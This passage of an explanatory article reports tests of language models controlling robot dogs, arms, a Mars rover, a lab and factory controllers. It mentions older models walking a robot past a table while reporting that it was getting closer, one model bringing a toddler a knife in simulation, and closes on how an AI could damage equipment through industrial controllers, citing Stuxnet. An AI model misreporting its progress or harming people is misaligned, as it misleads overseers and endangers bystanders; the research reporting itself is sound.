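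Practice was enough for a simple course but not for a harder one. On the simple course, each model got a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write all its commands in advance, without a camera. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, while other models needed several. On the harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded once, even after twenty practice runs. They had learned a sequence of commands for one hallway but had not learned a general way to plan from a map.

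The models also made little use of older events. In a memory test with the arm, the team deleted most of the record of an attempt, keeping only the first ten exchanges and the latest six or twelve. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse. Losing the middle of the record may not matter much when the plate is still in view, but a robot that has turned two corners needs a record of those turns.

Berman and colleagues also saw this weakness on a real Go2. They made too few runs to give success rates, but the failures resembled those in simulation. In one task, the robot started about 25 feet from an overturned table marked with a large blue X, with its back to the table. Models usually turned the robot until the table came into view and then walked it forward, but many stopped too early. Older models sometimes walked the robot past the table while reporting that it was getting closer.

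Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, detected the table's reflection in a glass door and ran the robot dog toward the door at speed. The researchers stopped the robot in time. The model had, in a sense, recognized the table correctly but got its location wrong.

Opus 4.6 was steering a robot dog with a crosshair on the camera picture when the dog came to a small trash can. The model recognised the can, noted that it was to the left of the crosshair, and concluded that the way was clear. The can was directly in front of the dog, which got a leg caught and dragged the can for a couple of metres. The crosshair had helped the model stay straight in a hallway, but it marks a line of sight, not the robot's width. With a depth overlay instead, Opus 4.6 turned towards some plants and an office water cooler, although there was open space on the other side.

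The team also asked models to steer the robot dog one lap around the office hallways using only its camera. Every model failed, whatever software and extra help the researchers gave it. Some walked past the opening to the next corridor. Others wrongly concluded that they had already turned into it, turned again, and headed the wrong way.

Later results in simulation are better. In the Galbot team's tests, Astra followed spoken-style route instructions in 92% of 50 attempts and found a named object in 82%, though it made long detours while searching. Those tests used other buildings and other robots, so they don't show whether Astra could get a real robot dog around Anthropic's office.

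Newer Claude models still misread their surroundings. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them in six everyday situations, first as text and then with a simulated robot to control. The models nearly always behaved well in text. With the robot, they often failed to understand what was around them, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so the figure doesn't predict how often this would happen in a real home.

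## Programming a robot arm from ready-made building blocks

The primitives in the ten-line plate program handled most of the task, so if the plate ends up on the stove, it is hard to tell how much credit belongs to the model and how much to the people who built the primitives. In CaP-X, published in March 2026 and later presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Fu and colleagues gave models the components of the convenient primitives instead of the primitives themselves.

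### One task at two levels

Suppose the arm has to lift a red cube. With high-level primitives, the program takes five lines:

```python
pos, quat = sample_grasp_pose("red cube")
open_gripper()
goto_pose(pos, quat, z_approach=0.1)
close_gripper()
goto_pose(pos + (0, 0, 0.25), quat)
```

With low-level primitives, a program for the same job might look like this:

```python
view = get_observation()["robot0_robotview"]
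depth = view["images"]["depth"][:, :, 0]
found = segment_sam3_text_prompt(view["images"]["rgb"], "red cube")
cube = max(found, key=lambda m: m["score"])["mask"]
grasps, scores = plan_grasp(depth, view["intrinsics"], cube.astype(int))
hand = view["pose_mat"] @ grasps[scores.argmax()]
pos, quat = hand[:3, 3], rotation_to_quaternion(hand[:3, :3])
open_gripper()
for height in (0.1, 0):
    move_to_joints(solve_ik(pos + (0, 0, height), quat))
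close_gripper()
move_to_joints(solve_ik(pos + (0, 0, 0.25), quat))
```

Both programs are illustrations that use CaP-X's function names, except for `rotation_to_quaternion`, which the model would have to write itself. This function converts the hand's orientation from a grid of nine numbers into the four that `solve_ik` accepts.

The longer program can go wrong in more ways. If the model leaves out the multiplication by `pose_mat`, which converts camera coordinates to room coordinates, Python raises no error and the hand goes to the wrong place. If the segmentation network finds no red cube, `max` receives an empty list and the program crashes before the arm moves.

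In return, the model gets more choice. `plan_grasp` returns many possible grips, while `sample_grasp_pose` returns only one. In one CaP-X test, a coding agent wrote a filter that preferred grips from above, which are safer on a table, even when the network had scored a sideways grip higher. In another, the program queried a vision network for the location of the "brown spill", then tried "stain" and "brown liquid" if that failed. Fu and colleagues argue that high-level primitives prevent strategies like these and hide whether a model could have handled the details itself.

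### Twelve models and seven programmers

The three strongest of the twelve models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models wrote programs for seven simulated tasks: lifting a cube, stacking two cubes, restacking cubes, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, lifting something with two arms, and passing an object from one arm to the other. Each setting had 100 trials per task.

When the models had only one attempt at the program, average success fell each time the researchers removed a form of help. The models did best with high-level primitives and exact object positions from the simulator. They did worse when real vision networks had to find the objects, worse again with low-level primitives, and worst when the documentation no longer included examples of how to call each function. Some of the drop came from programs that crashed, especially those written by weaker models,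 but programs that ran without crashing also failed at the task more often.

In the hardest setting, the best models succeeded a little over 30% of the time, while programs that people wrote using the same primitives averaged 88.5%.

The people had a large advantage, though. Seven members of the research team, each with at least two years of experience in programming robots, wrote the human programs and debugged them until they worked reliably. This took less than a day for each of the simple cube tasks and two to three weeks each for the peg and the two-arm handover, including time spent comparing and updating primitives. The models had one attempt and got no feedback from running it. Nobody measured a person's first draft, but it would presumably also have scored well below 88.5%.

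### Letting the model see what happened

Most of the models did better when they could read their program's printed output and error messages and then write another program. Adding the camera picture made them do worse than with text alone. Fu and colleagues suspect that models have rarely trained on code together with pictures of physical work.

A written description of the picture helped more than either. After each program ran, a vision model compared the new picture with the previous one and described what had changed and whether the task looked complete. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the descriptions, so weaker models may have improved partly because a stronger model interpreted the scene for them. The advantage of text may be temporary, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly better with pictures in the later tests by Berman and colleagues.

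The team built these descriptions into a coding agent called CaP-Agent0, along with two other aids. One was a library of nine functions that the agent could call instead of rewriting them. To build the library, the researchers collected successful low-level programs from all twelve models, and Gemini 3 Pro picked out functions that kept recurring, such as the orientation conversion and the filter for grips from above.

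The other aid was to generate more candidate programs at each turn. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each wrote three, and a further model call combined the nine into one. The combined programs usually had fallbacks from the start, whereas a single model tended to add them only after a failure. In one trial, for example, the grasp function returned a point close to the robot's base, and the model's next program checked for that fault.

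| Task | CaP-Agent0, successes in 100 trials | With a stricter instruction to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe up a spill | 100 | 98 |
| Stack two cubes | 98 | 100 |
| Lift a cube | 97 | 94 |
| Restack cubes | 89 | 88 |
| Lift with two arms | 74 | 66 |
| Hand over between arms | 20 | 12 |
| Insert a peg | 0 | 0 |

CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks, using only low-level primitives and its library of nine functions. This is a real improvement on 30%, but the human programs ran only once, while the agent could look at the result and try again. The library also came from programs for the same seven tasks, which may have helped a little.

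The agent scored zero on peg insertion. The low-level primitives give a program images and distances but no contact forces, so it can't detect whether the peg has touched the rim of the hole. The human-written programs must still have inserted the peg at least some of the time, because they averaged 88.5% across seven tasks, and a zero on one task would have limited that average to 85.7%. Some strategy therefore works without touch, but experienced people took weeks to find it, and the agent had about two minutes per trial.

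The last column of the table concerns a different weakness. The agent sometimes misjudged whether it had finished, so Fu and colleagues told it to assume nothing, distrust the printed output and look for evidence that every step had worked. Average success fell from 68% to 65%, a difference that may be due to chance. An agent usually has to check its work with the same camera and vision networks it used to do the work, so a stricter instruction gives it little new information. One generated program, for example, assumed the table was at a height of about zero and counted a cube as lifted if its average height exceeded 15 centimetres, so an error in the table's height would also make the check wrong.

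### Programs against trained policies

Fu and colleagues also compared CaP-Agent0 with three VLAs on LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated household tasks altered to differ from a VLA's training. They ran 50 trials on each of 30 tasks. In one version, objects had swapped places, and in the other, the instruction named a different object, such as the frying pan instead of the moka pot.

Two of the VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, failed almost completely. The third, π0.5, succeeded about 25% of the time when objects had swapped places but only about 1% when the instruction had changed. CaP-Agent0 succeeded about 20% of the time with swapped objects and 16% with changed instructions. Its program looks for whatever object the instruction names, so a new instruction requires no new training.

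With swapped objects, π0.5's success rate varied widely around its average. It was at least 88% on seven tasks and at most 2% on twenty. The model may have been repeating motions from its training that happened to suit some of the new arrangements. CaP-Agent0's successes were spread over many more tasks.

Neither method is good enough to use at these rates. The altered tasks were chosen to expose the weakness of VLAs, and on ordinary kitchen tasks the VLA that Berman and colleagues tested did better than any language model. CaP-Agent0 also had trouble with crowded scenes. Given the prompt "alphabet soup can", the segmentation network often marked a can of tomato sauce. The camera's slanted view led to tilted grips, and the arm often knocked over other objects because the motion planner did not check for collisions.

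Looking again was more useful when the robot could move around. In 25 simulated trials with a wheeled humanoid, CaP-Agent0 picked up a radio 56% of the time, compared with 36% for the human-written program. The robot often drove so close that it lost sight of the radio, and the agent then moved the robot to get a better view. For a soda can on the floor, the agent and the human-written program both succeeded 72% of the time.

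### Training a small model to write the program

The agent in those tests used three of the strongest models available. Fu and colleagues also tried training a small language model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Coder, with reinforcement learning. The model writes several programs for a task, the simulator runs and scores them, and the training makes the model more likely to write programs like the better ones.

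| Task | Before training | After training | Human program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, simulated | 25% | 80% | 93% |
| Stack two cubes, simulated | 4% | 44% | 73% |
| Wipe up a spill, simulated | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| Lift a cube, real arm | 24% | 84% | 92% |
| Stack two cubes, real arm | 12% | 76% | 84% |

The untrained model often skipped steps. In one stacking program, it moved the gripper above the green cube and opened it without having picked up the red cube. After training, it picked up the red cube first and calculated the release height from the sizes of both cubes instead of using a fixed five centimetres.

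The simulator gave exact object positions during training, so that a vision network's errors could not make a correct program fail. The skill still transferred to a real Franka arm with a camera, because the program called the same functions in both places. The real arm stacked cubes more reliably than the simulated one. The human-written program also did better on the real arm, so the real set-up may have been easier, and with only 25 trials the difference could easily be due to chance. The model was trained and tested on the same few jobs, so these results are weak evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar one.

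### Deciding again after every motion

CaP-Agent0 runs each program to the end before it looks at the result. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a system that looks more often, the Universal Robot-Agent Interface (URAI). One agent writes the tools beforehand, with guidance from a person. A second agent carries out the task by looking at the camera image, choosing a tool and the points in the image where the tool should act, waiting for the motion to finish, and then looking again.

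Each tool performs a complete motion. The pick-and-place tool, for example, approaches an object, grips it, carries it, puts it down and withdraws without further decisions by the model. The previous picture expires each time the robot moves, so the agent has to take a new one before it can use another tool.

Ge and colleagues chose five tasks from RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots: pouring liquid into a cup, pouring balls into a vase, folding clothes, swapping two blocks, and stacking three blocks. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the tools. Four models then attempted each task five times with URAI and five times by direct control. Two of them also tried a third method, in which they inspected the scene, wrote one program using the same tools, and let it run without making further decisions.

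| Model carrying out the task | Direct control | Program written in advance | URAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8% | not tested | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16% | 24% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16% | not tested | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 24% | 60% |
| Average | 18% | 24% | 53% |

For the two models that tried all three methods, URAI averaged 56%, while the program written in advance averaged 24%. Both used the same tools, so the difference comes from looking at the scene between motions. A program can check a tool's report, but the report only lists which stages of the motion the tool completed. The program can therefore carry on with an empty gripper, as the plate program could. An agent that looks at the next picture can see that the block is still on its old mat.

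Small failures also add up. Swapping the blocks takes six steps, because the arm has to make three moves, using an empty mat, and press a button after each one. Suppose, for illustration, that each step works 80% of the time. If nobody corrects a failure, all six steps work only 26% of the time. If the agent notices each failure and gets one more try, each step works 96% of the time and the whole task 78%. The measured difference was even larger. Programs written by the models swapped the blocks in one of ten episodes, while the same models succeeded in nine of ten when they chose the next motion after each one.

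The comparison with direct control is harder to interpret because some of URAI's tools were written with the test tasks in mind. The four models swapped the blocks in 19 of 20 episodes with URAI and in none with direct control. But the tools for this task already included a procedure for placing a block on a mat and pressing the button, so the tool writer had solved part of the problem in advance. Without the block swap, URAI's lead shrinks to 42.5% against 22.5%. The team also wrote a special pouring tool after a first round with the general one, then reran the ball task with it. As CaP-X also found, a convenient tool raises success on the tasks that suit it, but someone has to foresee those tasks and do the extra work.

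With five episodes per task, one success is worth 20 percentage points, which is the whole difference between Opus 5.5's 40% and Fable 5.1's 20% at folding clothes. The evidence for URAI's overall advantage over direct control is much stronger. Among 100 pairs of episodes matched by model, task and starting layout, only URAI succeeded in 40 and only direct control in 5.

When a person chose the tools and points, 23 of 25 episodes succeeded. The motions were therefore good enough for nearly all the tasks, and most of URAI's remaining failures come from the models' decisions about where to grip and what to do next.

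With URAI, three of the four models also finished episodes 1.3 to 1.5 times faster than with direct control. Astra needed about 6 motion commands per episode instead of 21. DeepSeek's model also gave far fewer commands but took longer to decide on each one, so it saved almost no time. These times don't include writing the tools.

On RoboDojo's public leaderboard, the best trained policy, Simate-beta, averaged 58.1% on these five tasks, according to the scores of 23 September 2026 that Ge and colleagues quote. Opus 5.5's 60% is higher by less than one episode, and the test conditions differed. Astra scored 34.4% on the leaderboard with a different set of tools, RoboProbe. Its average was higher with URAI, but it failed all five attempts at folding clothes, a task it completed 72% of the time with RoboProbe.

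Language models also do better on the leaderboard when objects appear in unfamiliar places. With randomised layouts, trained policies typically kept 12% to 16% of their usual success, while Astra with RoboProbe kept 87%.

### Real arms

Simple jobs on a real arm may not need special tools. Ge and colleagues report that the testing company Robocurve had Astra put a block into a bowl by controlling the arm directly, and the model succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. Trials took 2.5 minutes on average, with the arm limited to a quarter of its full speed and the model to 20 commands. Robocurve also says, on its page at the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, that Claude Fable 5 sometimes beat MolmoAct2 at simple tasks on the same kind of arm, but it gives no figures.

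Ge and colleagues repeated the block test with URAI on their own robot and succeeded in all three trials, each of which took about a minute. The robots and speed limits differed, so this doesn't prove that tools make the job faster.

Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) found such pick-and-place jobs too easy and chose harder ones for *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*. Their agent, Astra running in Codex, had no fixed set of tools for whole motions. During the task, it wrote short programs to measure a part's position or move the gripper, and changed them after seeing the result. The team judged success by hand, and the times and costs below are averages over successful trials.

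| Task on a real robot | Success | Time | Cost | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit eight parts into four pairs | 8 of 10 | 37 min | $16.62 | 5 of 5, 8 min |
| Build a pyramid of blocks | 10 of 10 | 22 min | $11.69 | 5 of 5, 10 min |
| Build two towers | 10 of 10 | 21 min | $9.92 | 5 of 5, 7 min |
| Build a six-block tower | 9 of 10 | 28 min | $14.93 | not tested |
| Turn six dice to a given number | 10 of 10 | 38 min | $21.07 | 5 of 5, 17 min |
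| Throw an object at a target | 9 of 10 | 11 min | $8.24 | 4 of 5, 4 min |
| Fold a towel, one fold at a time | 5 of 5 | 51 min | $24.14 | not tested |
| Fold a towel, both ends at once | 3 of 5 | 21 min | $7.46 | not tested |

These are strong results for a model without training on the robot, but the agent is slow. In one 49-minute assembly run, it spent 68% of the time planning and reasoning, and the robot moved for less than a quarter of the run. The faster version has the agent submit several steps at once and reuse its measurements. It stops and returns control when a measurement fails or the arm misses its target, so the agent can still correct mistakes.

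The assembly runs also show that an agent can respond to a failure nobody foresaw. In the 49-minute run, a tube fell over whenever the gripper released it. The agent tilted its grip by 15 degrees, lowered the tube upright, and withdrew the gripper to see whether the tube stayed standing. To fit the next part, it enlarged the camera picture, lowered the part gradually, and kept checking new pictures.

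CaP-Agent0 never inserted its peg, while this agent fitted parts together in most trials. This agent had a wrist camera, a newer model and up to two hours per trial, and it worked with different parts, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered most.

Jia and colleagues also compared their agent, which can change its code during a task, with programs that stay fixed during a trial. They prepared the fixed programs with ASPIRE, a method in which a coding agent refines a program over repeated attempts. The program for fitting two pairs of parts worked in all 25 simulated trials but in only two of five on the real robot. The pyramid program worked in every simulated trial but in only one of ten real ones. The agent succeeded in all 15 real trials. When the fixed programs worked, they took less than half as long as the agent and needed no further replies from the model. The researchers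 adapted ASPIRE to their robot themselves, so someone more familiar with the method might have got better results.

The model also makes a large difference. On the job with two pairs, Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in all five trials, Claude Fable 5.1 in three, GPT-5.6 Terra in one and GPT-5.6 Luna in none. Terra did better after the researchers gave it notes and programs that Astra had saved from earlier runs.

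Much of this depends on the object, as URAI's attempts at folding clothes show. Its pick-and-place tool at first rejected the shirt as too large to grip. A team member guided the programming agent through seven revisions that let the tool pinch a thin sheet, move both arms together and release cloth above a layer it had already folded. In simulation, the four models then folded the shirt in only 5 of 40 episodes, while a person using the same tool succeeded in 4 of 5. In most of the failures by Astra and Opus 5.5, the model chose the very tip of a sleeve for the first pinch, and the fingers closed without catching any cloth.

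On the real robot, Astra folded clothes in 8 of 10 trials. Scoring may explain part of that difference, because the simulator requires the sleeves and hems to line up within set limits, while a person judged the real folds. The real robot also could not regulate its grip force, so the agent could decide where to pinch the cloth but not how hard.

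## Machines that already run on written commands: a Mars rover, laboratory robots and factory controllers

Grip force is a problem for robots that must handle arbitrary objects, but many machines don't have to. A laboratory robot carries plastic plates of one standard size, and a factory controller switches motors and valves that are bolted in place. Engineers solved the physical problems in advance and designed these machines to carry out written commands, which a language model can produce without any dexterity.

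### Two drives on Mars

In December 2025, Claude planned two drives for Perseverance, NASA's Mars rover. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California operates the rover but cannot steer it live. Mars was about 362 million kilometres away at the time, so a radio signal took 20 minutes to arrive.

The rover's human drivers therefore plan each route before the rover moves. They study pictures of the terrain and data on the rover's condition, then set waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover starts a new set of instructions. They send the plan by radio and see the result only afterwards. People had planned rover drives this way for 28 years, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). A bad route can end a mission. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

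For the two December drives, JPL's engineers used Claude, running in Claude Code, to place the waypoints. They first gave it data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude examined orbital images and slope data and identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It built a path from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its route, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which JPL originally developed for an earlier Mars mission.

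The engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. The simulation predicted where the rover would be at each stage and what hazards it would meet. The drivers also reviewed the route and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. In one place the path ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, so the drivers divided that part of the route more precisely.

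Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. JPL says the route was planned "without the input of human route planners", from the same imagery and data that human planners use. Anthropic's more detailed account contradicts both claims, because the drivers had extra images and changed the route because of them. The change may have been small, but it concerned sand, which had trapped the rover Spirit.

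Between waypoints, on-board software called AutoNav steers around obstacles that the rover's cameras detect. Loupia (2026) reported in August, in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars*, that AutoNav already handles nearly all of the driving. It can't plan far ahead because it has only the rover's view. Claude planned farther ahead using the view from orbit, and its waypoints presumably did not have to avoid every rock.

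Speed was no obstacle either. Claude had finished its part before the rover moved, and the rover averaged under three centimetres a second on the second drive, which took two and a half hours.

Two successful drives are good evidence that Claude can write a usable route when experts check it, but they provide little evidence of how often it would write a dangerous one. Neither account compares its routes with routes people planned over the same ground. JPL's engineers estimate that Claude would halve planning time, but Anthropic gives no measurements for this. Eight months after the drives, Loupia still described AI route planning as something NASA was testing.

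### A laboratory that takes its orders as data

Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, runs an automated laboratory in Boston that customers can use remotely. Each instrument sits on its own cart with a robotic arm, and a track carries plates between carts. The arms pick up only plates of a standard format, so they avoid most of the trouble that CaP-Agent0 had with cubes and soup cans.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues from Ginkgo and OpenAI connected this laboratory to OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins without living cells, in a mixture of DNA, the working contents of broken-up bacteria, and ingredients such as salts, sugars and amino acids. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure the yield by its brightness.

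GPT-5 designed each experiment as a data file that listed what should go into the 384 small wells of a plate. A typical plate held four copies each of 78 recipes, plus controls. Validation software rejected designs that used a reagent the laboratory did not have, required a volume the machines could not dispense, or left out the controls. Because some designs failed these checks, the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as needed.

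Ginkgo's software converted each accepted design into steps for the instruments, which dispensed the liquids, kept the plate warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. The results went back to GPT-5, which wrote notes on them and designed the next plates. This was a closed loop like the ones that balance robots, but each correction took at least a day.

| Step | Plates | What changed beforehand |
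|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | GPT-5 started without examples or data |
| 1 | 32 | results from Step 0 |
| 2 | 64 | some new reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | internet access, a computer, more data, the paper with the previous record, better DNA and better cell extract |
| 4 | 62 | no major change |
| 5 | 128 | a new way of choosing which designs to run |

In six months, the laboratory ran 480 plates designed by GPT-5, testing 29,527 different recipes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives larger totals of 580 plates and 36,000 recipes, presumably because it includes plates from outside the six steps. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

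It is hard to say how much of this is GPT-5's achievement. The largest improvement came at Step 3, when the team changed six things at once. Two of them, the better DNA and cell extract, came from Ginkgo's staff. Another was the paper by the team that held the record. That team's leader, Michael Jewett, told *Nature* that the new recipe is "broadly similar" to his own. Buntz (2026) reports this in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* and adds that Jewett's team had tested only 1,231 recipes. Ginkgo's laboratory tested 24 times as many, and some of the gain may come from that alone.

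The comparison is weaker because the $698 comes from the earlier team's published figures, not from a repeat of its recipe with Ginkgo's improved extract. Both costs are also for protein made in small tubes, which get more oxygen than the wells of a plate and so yield more protein. Ginkgo's staff tested the leading recipes from Step 3 in tubes by hand. The record recipe yielded only about a tenth as much protein in the automated laboratory's plates as it did in tubes.

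The best evidence for GPT-5's own contribution comes from before Step 3. Without internet access or the earlier team's paper, it suggested replacing the expensive high-energy building blocks of RNA used as ingredients with a cheaper form. That substitution had been central to the earlier record. GPT-5 thus showed some understanding of the chemistry, though on only one protein. When the team tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, only six were produced in amounts visible in a standard laboratory test.

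People did most of the work that needed hands. They grew the bacteria and broke them open, prepared the reagents, and loaded and unloaded the machines. On the early plates, supposedly identical wells often differed by more than 40%. GPT-5 criticised this variation in its notes but could not fix the physical causes. Ginkgo's staff diluted some stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solid particles. The typical variation fell to 17%.

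Ginkgo's staff, not GPT-5, wrote all the protocols that ran the instruments. GPT-5 could choose only the contents of the wells. Smith and colleagues set this limit so that the model would work on recipes instead of debugging. The limit also meant that a mistake by GPT-5 could spoil a plate but could hardly send a robotic arm in the wrong direction.

Two of the 480 plates had serious mistakes, which the team discovered only after running them. In one design, GPT-5 changed a fixed volume of buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the wells received more liquid than the specification allowed. The team added a check against this. In the other, GPT-5's code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, and the wells ended up with only two sugars, glucose and ribose. The file was valid and the machines could execute it, so the laboratory prepared a plate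 that could not produce any protein.

### Factory code that compiles but does the wrong thing

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that runs industrial equipment such as conveyors, pumps and presses. In each cycle, called a scan, it reads the inputs, runs its program and updates the outputs. It typically repeats this many times a second. Engineers often write the program in a language called Structured Text.

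Suppose a camera above a conveyor belt detects faulty bottles. Four variables, Q0 to Q3, record whether the bottle at each of four stations is faulty, with 1 for faulty and 0 for good. When the belt moves forward one station, the program has to move each value along and store the camera's newest result, D0:

```
Q3 := Q2;
Q2 := Q1;
Q1 := Q0;
Q0 := D0;
```

The order matters because each line uses the values left by the lines above it. If the program starts with `Q0 := D0` and works forward, it copies the new value into all four variables. If all four bottles are faulty and the next one is good, the variables should go from 1111 to 0111, but the forward version sets them to 0000, and the three remaining faulty bottles stay on the belt.

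The bottles are an illustration, but Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, found the same mistake in a program by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The compiler, which turns source code into executable code, accepted the program. The program also ran to the end with the right final outputs, because a reset two scans later had cleared the wrong values.

To catch such mistakes, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 301 small programming tasks. Each task has a written specification and a hidden reference program that two PLC engineers reviewed. The test software gives the model's program and the reference program the same inputs and compares all their outputs after every scan. Any difference counts as a failure. The table shows the results when each model wrote one program per task without further help.

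| Model | Compiles | Behaves correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 84.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.7% | 82.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.0% | 79.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 72.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.4% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.1% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 69.1% | 58.5% |

On average, 85% of the programs compiled and 75% behaved correctly. When a method used the compiler's error messages to repair programs, 91% compiled but only 74% behaved correctly. Compiler messages help a model write valid code, but they don't show whether the code will, for example, open a valve at the right time.

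Several of the errors involved timing. One program was meant to switch on a light when a sensor detected motion, then use a timer to keep it on for a while afterwards. The model's code ran the timer before giving it the sensor's current reading, so the light came on one scan late. Nobody would notice that delay in a light, but it might matter in a press or a cutter.

These brief errors are easy to miss. Five of the models wrote 157 programs that ran to the end but produced wrong outputs at some point. Checking only the last scan would have missed 98 of them, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34.

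The models' own tests were unreliable. Chen and colleagues had models write tests from the specification before writing the program, then ran some of these tests on the correct reference programs. The reference program passed every test that was run in only 75 of 138 sets. Even so, generating five programs, repairing those that didn't compile and using the tests to choose among them raised the average success rate from 75% to 83%.

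The newest models might well do better, since the test included none as recent as GPT-6 Astra. But the tasks were small, with a median reference program of 29 lines, and success fell from 87% for programs of up to 20 lines to 49% for those of more than 80. Chen and colleagues also caution that matching a reference program does not show that code is physically safe. Their test ran on simulated time, without a real controller or motor.

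Longer programs that have to fit into an existing project are closer to factory work. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness for such work, built with help from engineers at the robot maker KUKA and its parent company, Midea. The coding agent reads the existing project, writes the new part, and then has to pass three checks. It reviews the program against the specification, compiles it, and runs a test copy with artificial inputs to see how the outputs respond. Any edit cancels earlier results, so the agent can't test one version and deliver another.

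Averaged over seven models, SemaPLC passed 72.6% of 117 stand-alone tasks, though a program could pass with only 80% of the required properties confirmed. On 65 tasks inside larger projects, it scored an average of 52.2 out of 100 for matching the outputs of the reference programs, compared with 31.4 for the best competing method. That is still far too low for controlling equipment such as a boiler. Tu and colleagues also report that AI assistance cut PLC development time at KUKA by an average of 45%, but this figure comes from the company's internal projects and has not been independently checked.

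Chen and colleagues ran a version of SemaPLC on their own benchmark, using GPT-4o and a limited budget. Its strict final check accepted 75 programs, of which 69 were correct, but it also rejected 42 correct ones. For a controller that could hurt someone, rejecting a correct program is safer than accepting a faulty one. Overall, 46% of the programs were correct, compared with 73% when GPT-4o simply wrote one program per task. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a fair comparison, because their limits on cost and repairs may have worsened SemaPLC's results.

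### Machine tools

Computer-controlled drills, mills and lathes use a simpler language called G-code, in which most lines specify one movement or setting. This program drills a hole 10 millimetres deep:

```
G21 G90          (millimetres, absolute positions)
S1200 M3         (start the drill at 1,200 turns a minute)
G0 X20 Y15 Z5    (move fast to 5 mm above the surface)
G1 Z-10 F100     (drill down at 100 mm a minute)
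G0 Z5            (pull out fast)
M5               (stop the drill)
```

A single wrong character here can break the drill. If the fourth line begins with `G0`, the program is still valid, but the machine pushes the drill into the metal at its top travelling speed.

*Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early test in which GPT-4 wrote better tool paths than GPT-3.5 but could handle only simple operations such as drilling. Both models are now old, so that limit may no longer apply. *GLLM* (2025) introduced a tool that translates plain-language instructions into G-code. It uses a small language model that was trained further on machining data and corrects its own programs.

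One of GLLM's checks calculates the Hausdorff distance between the planned tool path and a safe one. This is the largest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other. If the paths match except where the tool dips 4 millimetres into a clamp, the distance is 4 millimetres, and the check can reject the program. But the measure depends only on the shape of the path. A drill that enters the metal much too fast follows the same line as one at the right speed, so its Hausdorff distance is zero.

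*Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) proposes adding a formal mathematical layer to this approach. A proof can rule out a certain kind of error for every path that satisfies its assumptions, while a measured distance applies to only one path. The proof still depends on an accurate description of the machine, including any clamp an operator has recently fitted.

### Protection outside the program

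Simulation, review and testing happen before the machine moves, and each can miss an error. So industrial machines usually also have protection that works even if the control program is wrong.

The simplest kind is a hard-wired interlock. When someone opens the guard door of a milling machine, a switch breaks an electrical circuit and the motors lose power. An emergency stop button works in a similar way. These circuits are separate from the program, so no edit to it can disable them.

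Many plants also have a separate safety controller, often with its own sensors, that runs a much simpler program and shuts the process down when, for example, the pressure in a tank passes a limit. Engineers normally restrict access to it more tightly than to the main controller, so a coding agent that can change the production program should not be able to change the safety program.

Other limits look similar but are weaker. The Franka arm's collision stop, for example, depends on a threshold that a user can raise in software. SemaPLC's agent reviews its own work, including a check for dangerous commands during an alarm. If it misinterprets the alarm, it may repeat the error in the review.

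Interlocks also cover only the hazards that someone foresaw. A guard switch protects the operator's hands but does nothing about faulty bottles. On Mars, an emergency stop from Earth would arrive 20 minutes late, which is one reason JPL checks a route so carefully before sending it.

### Do weak hands limit the harm?

Even if an AI system can't control a robot well enough to tie a shoelace, it could still cause physical damage through a machine that runs on written commands, because the machine already supplies the physical ability. To do so, it needs access to the controller, working code, and a process that becomes dangerous when run incorrectly.

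People have already used code to damage machines without touching them. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz by changing the commands that industrial controllers sent to their motors. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant and a way to get the code inside. A language model attempting the same kind of attack would not need robot hands either.

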